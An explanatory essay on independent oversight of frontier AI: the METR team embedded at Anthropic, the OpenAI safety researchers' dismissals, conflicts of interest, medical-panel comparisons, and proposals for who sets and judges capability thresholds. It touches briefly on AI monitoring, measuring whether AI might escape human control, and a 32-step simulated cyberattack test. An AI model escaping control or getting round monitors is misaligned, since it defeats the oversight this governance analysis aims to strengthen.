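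A dispute over three dismissals has raised the separate question of whether a developer's staff can safely talk to evaluators. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that all three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

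Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The messages and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff would help settle the matter.

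The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. Evaluators learn a lot from what employees volunteer, so employees need to know in advance what they can share. METR had access and still published criticism of OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the company announced the dismissals.

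### Is METR a meaningful check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced the METR team's terms. Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside by that standard.

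Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers include a similar test, but they cover only current relationships, so a former partner or housemate might pass. The essay can't show that any of the six people now at Anthropic has such a tie. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the results, which would be a cheap way to check for these ties.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. Curi reports that one Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. FDA advisers with industry ties tended to have stronger research records, which gives this argument some support. But a shared office or a friendship doesn't add expertise, and METR could hire people from developers but keep them off reviews of their former employers.

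Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a RAND Corporation program that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money Coefficient gave RAND was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved. A donation that passes through two organizations probably creates less pressure than a fee from the company under review, though METR's donors may still prefer some findings to others. METR's free use of models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars, is a more direct benefit.

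Revocable access is a more serious problem than the donations. Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could decline to invite it again, and the right to publish is of little use to an evaluator without access. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. METR also wants access to other developers, who can see how it treats Anthropic.

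METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, so the six people inside Anthropic make up roughly a sixth of the organization. They could check a few important judgments carefully, but they can't follow everything a company with thousands of employees does.

Gyges goes further and accuses Amodei of using METR to undermine real regulation. The essay offers no direct evidence of that motive, and some of Anthropic's conduct suggests otherwise. The company has said that every frontier developer should allow embedded evaluators. It also aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support these evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

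METR's record is the best evidence that it can disagree with Anthropic. It criticized Anthropic's reasoning in both the February and the August Risk Reports, but agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would do this if the risk really was low. So would an evaluator that was friendly with Anthropic and willing to criticize its reasoning but reluctant to dispute its conclusions. The two would reach different conclusions only if the evidence pointed to high risk.

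METR also has an intellectual stake in frontier safety policies, because it introduced the idea in 2023. It might want them to look workable, although it can also win attention by exposing their failures.

Even a fully independent evaluator would have trouble auditing a threshold determination today. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have companies make the evidence public, so that others can develop standards. Anthropic's redactions make that harder, even if METR is trustworthy.

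Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that evaluators need suitable expertise as well as access, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require a copy of the model. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

### How this compares with medicine

The table sets these arrangements beside the rules for guideline panels from the Institute of Medicine and the Guidelines International Network.

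| Arrangement | Chair or final decision | Funding | Recusal or exclusion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical panels | A chair or lead co-chair without conflicts | Funders have no role in the guideline | Members with direct financial conflicts don't vote | Members declare interests before selection and update them at meetings |
| Formal reviews at Anthropic | Anthropic's executives | Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies | No one with a financial interest or close personal ties | Reviewers comment on redactions, but needn't publish their own interests |
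| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic's executives | METR takes no cash from developers, but accepts free model use | METR staff on other Anthropic projects stay out | METR can report its access and dispute redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic pays directly | No industry standard | Anthropic announced the payments, but no industry standard covers what evaluators report |
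| METR's work with OpenAI | OpenAI's chief executive | METR takes no cash from developers, but accepts free model use | METR says an investigator's spouse joined OpenAI's foundation board only after the work ended | METR published its findings on OpenAI's monitoring |

METR's funding compares well on independence with that of many medical societies, and Anthropic has a rule on personal ties, which medical rules often neglect. The biggest difference is that the company with the conflict of interest makes the final decision in each of these arrangements, whereas a medical panel's chair shouldn't have a conflict.

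Anthropic doesn't have to follow a reviewer's advice, although it planned corrections after METR criticized the February report. METR later raised doubts about the July models, but Anthropic's own determination stood.

Evaluators have even less influence over where the threshold is set. METR had to judge the July models against Anthropic's newly revised wording. An evaluator in that position can catch a developer misapplying its own rule, but it can't change a rule that is too lenient.

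## How could AI thresholds be set more independently?

Outsiders would need a share in four decisions to shape thresholds as well as check them: what to measure, where to draw the line, whether a model has crossed it, and what follows if it has. Anthropic itself favors a version of this, writing in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably "governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties". These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether each argument is good enough. Until then, standards organizations and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic doesn't say who would write the thresholds.

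### Six candidates

The entries in this table are judgments about what is typical, and a well-designed body could do better.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to secret evidence | Speed | Authority | Funding | Its own conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest on its own models | Complete | Days | Its own models only | Its revenue | Pays for the safeguards |
| Industry body | High | What members choose to share | Months | Members' consent | Members | Members share an interest in cheap rules |
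| Standards organization | Mixed | Little | Years | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard | Fees and sales | Large companies can send the most experts |
| Licensed private verifier | High | Deep, under contract | Weeks | Whatever its license gives it | Usually the company under review | Wants to be hired again |
| Independent expert panel | High, but few people qualify | Only if someone grants it | Months | Usually advisory | Government or charity | Members' past and future jobs, and published opinions |
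| Government institute or regulator | Varies, and industry pays more | Can demand it, if the law allows | Months to years | Binding, if the law allows | Taxes or levies | Politics, and a wish to lead in AI |

The developer knows the most but has the worst conflict of interest, while a regulator can have the most authority but often struggles to hire experts. This is a good reason to divide the four decisions among several bodies.

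Developers are well placed to suggest what to measure, and have already done some of this together. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) describes a consensus on biology. Members' policies contained variations of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

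The forum left each developer to judge what counts as "significant", and it didn't choose between a moving baseline and a fixed one, which eventually goes out of date. Members also describe attackers differently. OpenAI calls someone with a basic technical background a novice, whereas Microsoft gives a science education as an example of medium skill.

Members of an industry body also have to agree, which favors the threshold that the least demanding company will accept. A proposal for automated research shows how this can weaken a threshold. Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, and arrived at AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Three months at that speed would bring 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double speed, which is Anthropic's threshold, would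 also bring 12 extra months but would never reach the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues mean theirs as a minimum, so any company could keep a stricter one.

A standards organization could fix the conditions of a test. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues would in effect require stronger safeguards if a model completes the whole 32-step attack on a simulated network even once. They would fix the computing budget in advance, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. They would also fix the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50, so a developer that picks the number of attempts can influence the result without cheating.

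Government institutes and private verifiers are better suited to judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack, which shows that outsiders can run such tests. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence that developers lack about who might misuse them.

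*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for private verifiers. It describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The paper proposes that auditors should have to disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts should stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people should have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A new nonprofit, an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from the proposal, although this experience also helps them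 see its practical problems.

Only a government can make an unwilling developer stop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments authorize the largest training runs and deny large stocks of advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight. American states have done much less. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, finds that California's law, which lets companies design their own risk management, has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In July, Anterola and colleagues found no legal instrument that could enforce a common threshold on all developers.

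### Separating values from measurement

Setting the threshold is the hardest decision to assign because it involves both values and facts. Someone must judge how much extra risk the public should accept in return for AI's benefits, and someone must determine how capable a model must be to create that much risk. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have a regulator state the tolerable risk and experts then work out which capabilities would exceed it.

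Supporters of having a regulator set thresholds argue mainly that it would be more legitimate, because the company that profits from a model shouldn't decide how much risk strangers must bear. A public limit would also make different dangers comparable. If a government accepts ten expected deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks, it should have a reason for accepting 100 from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

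Other industries don't supply an obvious number for acceptable risk. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators have mostly copied limits from elsewhere, though some have looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Dutch nuclear regulators are especially averse to large accidents, and accept only a hundredth of the probability for an accident that kills ten times as many people.

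Experts would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm and estimates how likely each step is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method for doing so and applies it to cyberattacks. Developers have done little of this. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework 9% on its method of modeling risk and recommended explicit estimates of the probability and size of each harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is.

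### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. It starts from the earlier case of a weapon that could kill 10,000 people. In that case, a public body allowed at most ten extra expected deaths a year, so AI could raise the chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Experts now have to connect that figure to something they can test. Suppose that they have a test of laboratory troubleshooting, scored from 0 to 100. They estimate that a model scoring 50 raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.0125 percentage points, and that every ten points above that doubles the rise:

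rise = 0.0125 × 2^((score − 50) ÷ 10)

The rise reaches 0.05 at a score of 70, so that is the capability threshold if the experts are exactly right.

They won't be. Suppose that the true rise is equally likely to be a quarter of their estimate, the same as their estimate, or four times as large. These errors don't cancel out, because the highest possibility adds more expected deaths than the lowest removes. On average, the true rise is

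(0.25 + 1 + 4) ÷ 3 = 1.75

times the estimate. To keep expected deaths at ten, the threshold has to fall to about 62. A more cautious public body might insist that the limit hold even if the highest possibility is true, which would lower the threshold to 50.

| How the public body treats uncertainty | Largest estimated rise allowed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.05 points | 70 |
| Keeps average harm within the limit | 0.029 points | 62 |
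| Keeps harm within the limit even on the highest estimate | 0.0125 points | 50 |

If models gained ten points a year, the most cautious rule would require safeguards two years earlier than the least cautious. Choosing among the three rules is another value judgment, so the public body should do it before the experts announce their estimates.

Under either of the two stricter rules, better evidence would usually raise the threshold by narrowing the range of possibilities. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fund research into how dangerous their models are. But they would also prefer research that finds little danger, so someone else should choose the researchers.

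The same method can help decide what a developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. If safeguards prevented three-quarters of the extra successful attacks, the estimated harm would stay within the limit up to a score of 90. Above that score, the developer would need stronger safeguards or would have to keep the model off the market.

Real numbers are much harder to find, especially for biology. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose attackers already succeed at the planning stage 80% of the time. Even perfect help with planning would multiply their overall chance of success by only 1.25. The physical stages probably limit attackers more, but no test shared across companies covers all six stages, and there are too few past attacks to check an estimate against.

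For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds rather than determine them. They also suggest having different people estimate different stages, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the total toward a convenient answer.

### The medical checklist applied to an AI threshold

The checklist that medical researchers wrote for changes to disease definitions can also be used to test whether a developer has justified a new threshold. The table applies it to Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its automated-research threshold, which added a second condition for counting progress as doubled. The table covers only what Anthropic published in the policy at the time, not its further discussion in the August Risk Report, five weeks after the change took effect.

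| Item | Disclosed? | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Definition changes | Yes | Both wordings are public, though the changelog omits the change from "could" to "likely" |
| Number affected | No | Nothing on which models or periods would be classified differently |
| Trigger | Partly | "Further issues that have come up in discussion", with one example, but not who raised them or how fast research was then moving |
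| Prognostic ability | Partly | An argument that steady progress may well stay steady, but no test of which wording better predicts runaway progress |
| Precision and accuracy | No | Only an admission that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |
| Potential benefits | Partly | A closer match to the danger Anthropic has in mind, with no estimate of the false alarms avoided |
| Potential harms | No | Nothing on the risks of later safeguards or a later compulsory outside review |
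| Balance | No | No weighing of benefits against harms |

The second item is the most important omission because it would show whether the change had any practical effect. Anthropic could have answered it in a sentence without revealing how it trains its models.

Medical panels don't necessarily do better. In *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset*, Sanders, Thomas and colleagues (2019) applied the checklist to two changes that American psychiatrists had made six years earlier. The psychiatrists had raised the age by which symptoms must appear from seven to 12, and had stopped requiring that the early symptoms cause impairment. Their estimate of how many more children would be diagnosed came from one study that included only 68 children with the disorder, and it ignored the change to the impairment requirement. They had no evidence on benefits or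 harms for the children who would be newly diagnosed. The main document explaining their reasons had also disappeared from their association's website, whereas Anthropic keeps a public changelog.

### Objections

Few people understand frontier AI and have no stake in it, and those who do may later acquire one. *Trust but Verify* lists 18 writers and advisers. Since doing that work, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and two Coefficient Giving, a funder whose money comes largely from investors in Anthropic. But not every role needs both expertise and independence. Deciding how many expected deaths to accept takes no knowledge of machine learning. Developers' employees can explain the evidence to a panel and leave before it votes, as some medical panels already require. Excluding them altogether could backfire, since FDA committees lost a lot of expertise when Congress did something similar.

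A public body would also be slow, whereas a new model can make a test obsolete in months. Separating the two questions helps, because the tolerable risk shouldn't change every time a model does. The American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, for example, dates from 1988. Experts would have to update the capability thresholds much more often, and might have to replace the tests as well as the passing scores. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers plan for both kinds of change. If the experts fell behind, the developer could set its own provisional threshold, provided it was at least as strict as the last official one.

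Giving more outsiders access increases the chance of a leak, which could help criminals or speed up a rival's research. But the body that sets the tolerable level of risk doesn't need company secrets. Judging a model does require them, but a few evaluators could read the most sensitive material at the developer's office under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. The remaining risk of leaks has to be weighed against the risk that nobody outside the company notices a mistake.

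Political interference is a more serious problem. One official was able to dismiss the entire US vaccine committee andQuickly replace it, and a government eager to win an AI race might want lax thresholds. A numerical limit would at least make any loosening visible, because a minister would have to announce that the government now accepted 100 expected deaths a year instead of ten. That is harder to defend than a new definition of "significantly". The whole system would also be harder to capture if different bodies set the limit, derived the threshold and judged the models. None of this would stop a determined government with a majority, so companies should remain free to be stricter than the law.

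Collman and colleagues argue that sound risk management means putting a number on uncertainty even when the number is a guess, because others can then criticize and improve it. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

A rough estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. That figure relies on an estimate that all cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which could be five times too high. If it is, the added harm would still be about $14 billion, far above their reference point of $1 billion. But if access is limited to trusted customers, whether the added harm exceeds $1 billion depends on the assumptions, and a regulator shouldn't claim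 to know. Even the conclusion about public access is provisional, because the other inputs are also the researchers' own guesses and the estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders.

### Changes that need no new institution

Developers could adopt several reforms without waiting for a law. The easiest is to give notice before loosening a threshold, while still letting stricter rules take effect at once. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. If it had announced the July revision on the same date but given 30 days' notice, the April wording would still have applied on July 15, the coverage date of its August Risk Report, and critics could have asked about the change before it took effect.

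The developer should publish the eight checklist answers with the notice, including its best estimate of which models would be classified differently. For the next two or three models, it should report the result under both the old and new definitions. METR did something similar in May, when it published the original and updated versions of one of its reviews and described the differences.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows why reporting results under both the old and new thresholds would be useful. Before May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledged in April that, at face value, those words already described Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. The company said this very literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. It then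 changed the test to whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August Risk Report found that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The revision may well describe the danger better, but it looks looser in practice than its wording alone suggests, which reporting both results would have made obvious.

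Developers could also publish a record of interests for everyone who drafts a threshold or judges whether a model has crossed it. The record should list each person's shareholdings in broad bands, any bonus that depends on a launch, and any public predictions they have made about the ability in question. Koessler and colleagues disclose in their paper that one author's spouse holds shares in a frontier AI company. Most senior employees of a developer would have to declare more than that, so the record would identify few people without conflicts. But it would show whether the person who judged a model was also responsible for launching it.

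A company can prepare financially for the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's first policy promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Collman and colleagues noticed that a later version had dropped the promise, and that no other developer they reviewed had made one. Restoring it would be expensive, but it would weaken the incentive to find that a model is just below the threshold.

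Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act under the existing rules, which have allowed it to demand an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report and thinks it should at least do so for the next one. The trustees could announce that they will request a public review whenever Anthropic loosens a threshold or calls a determination close.
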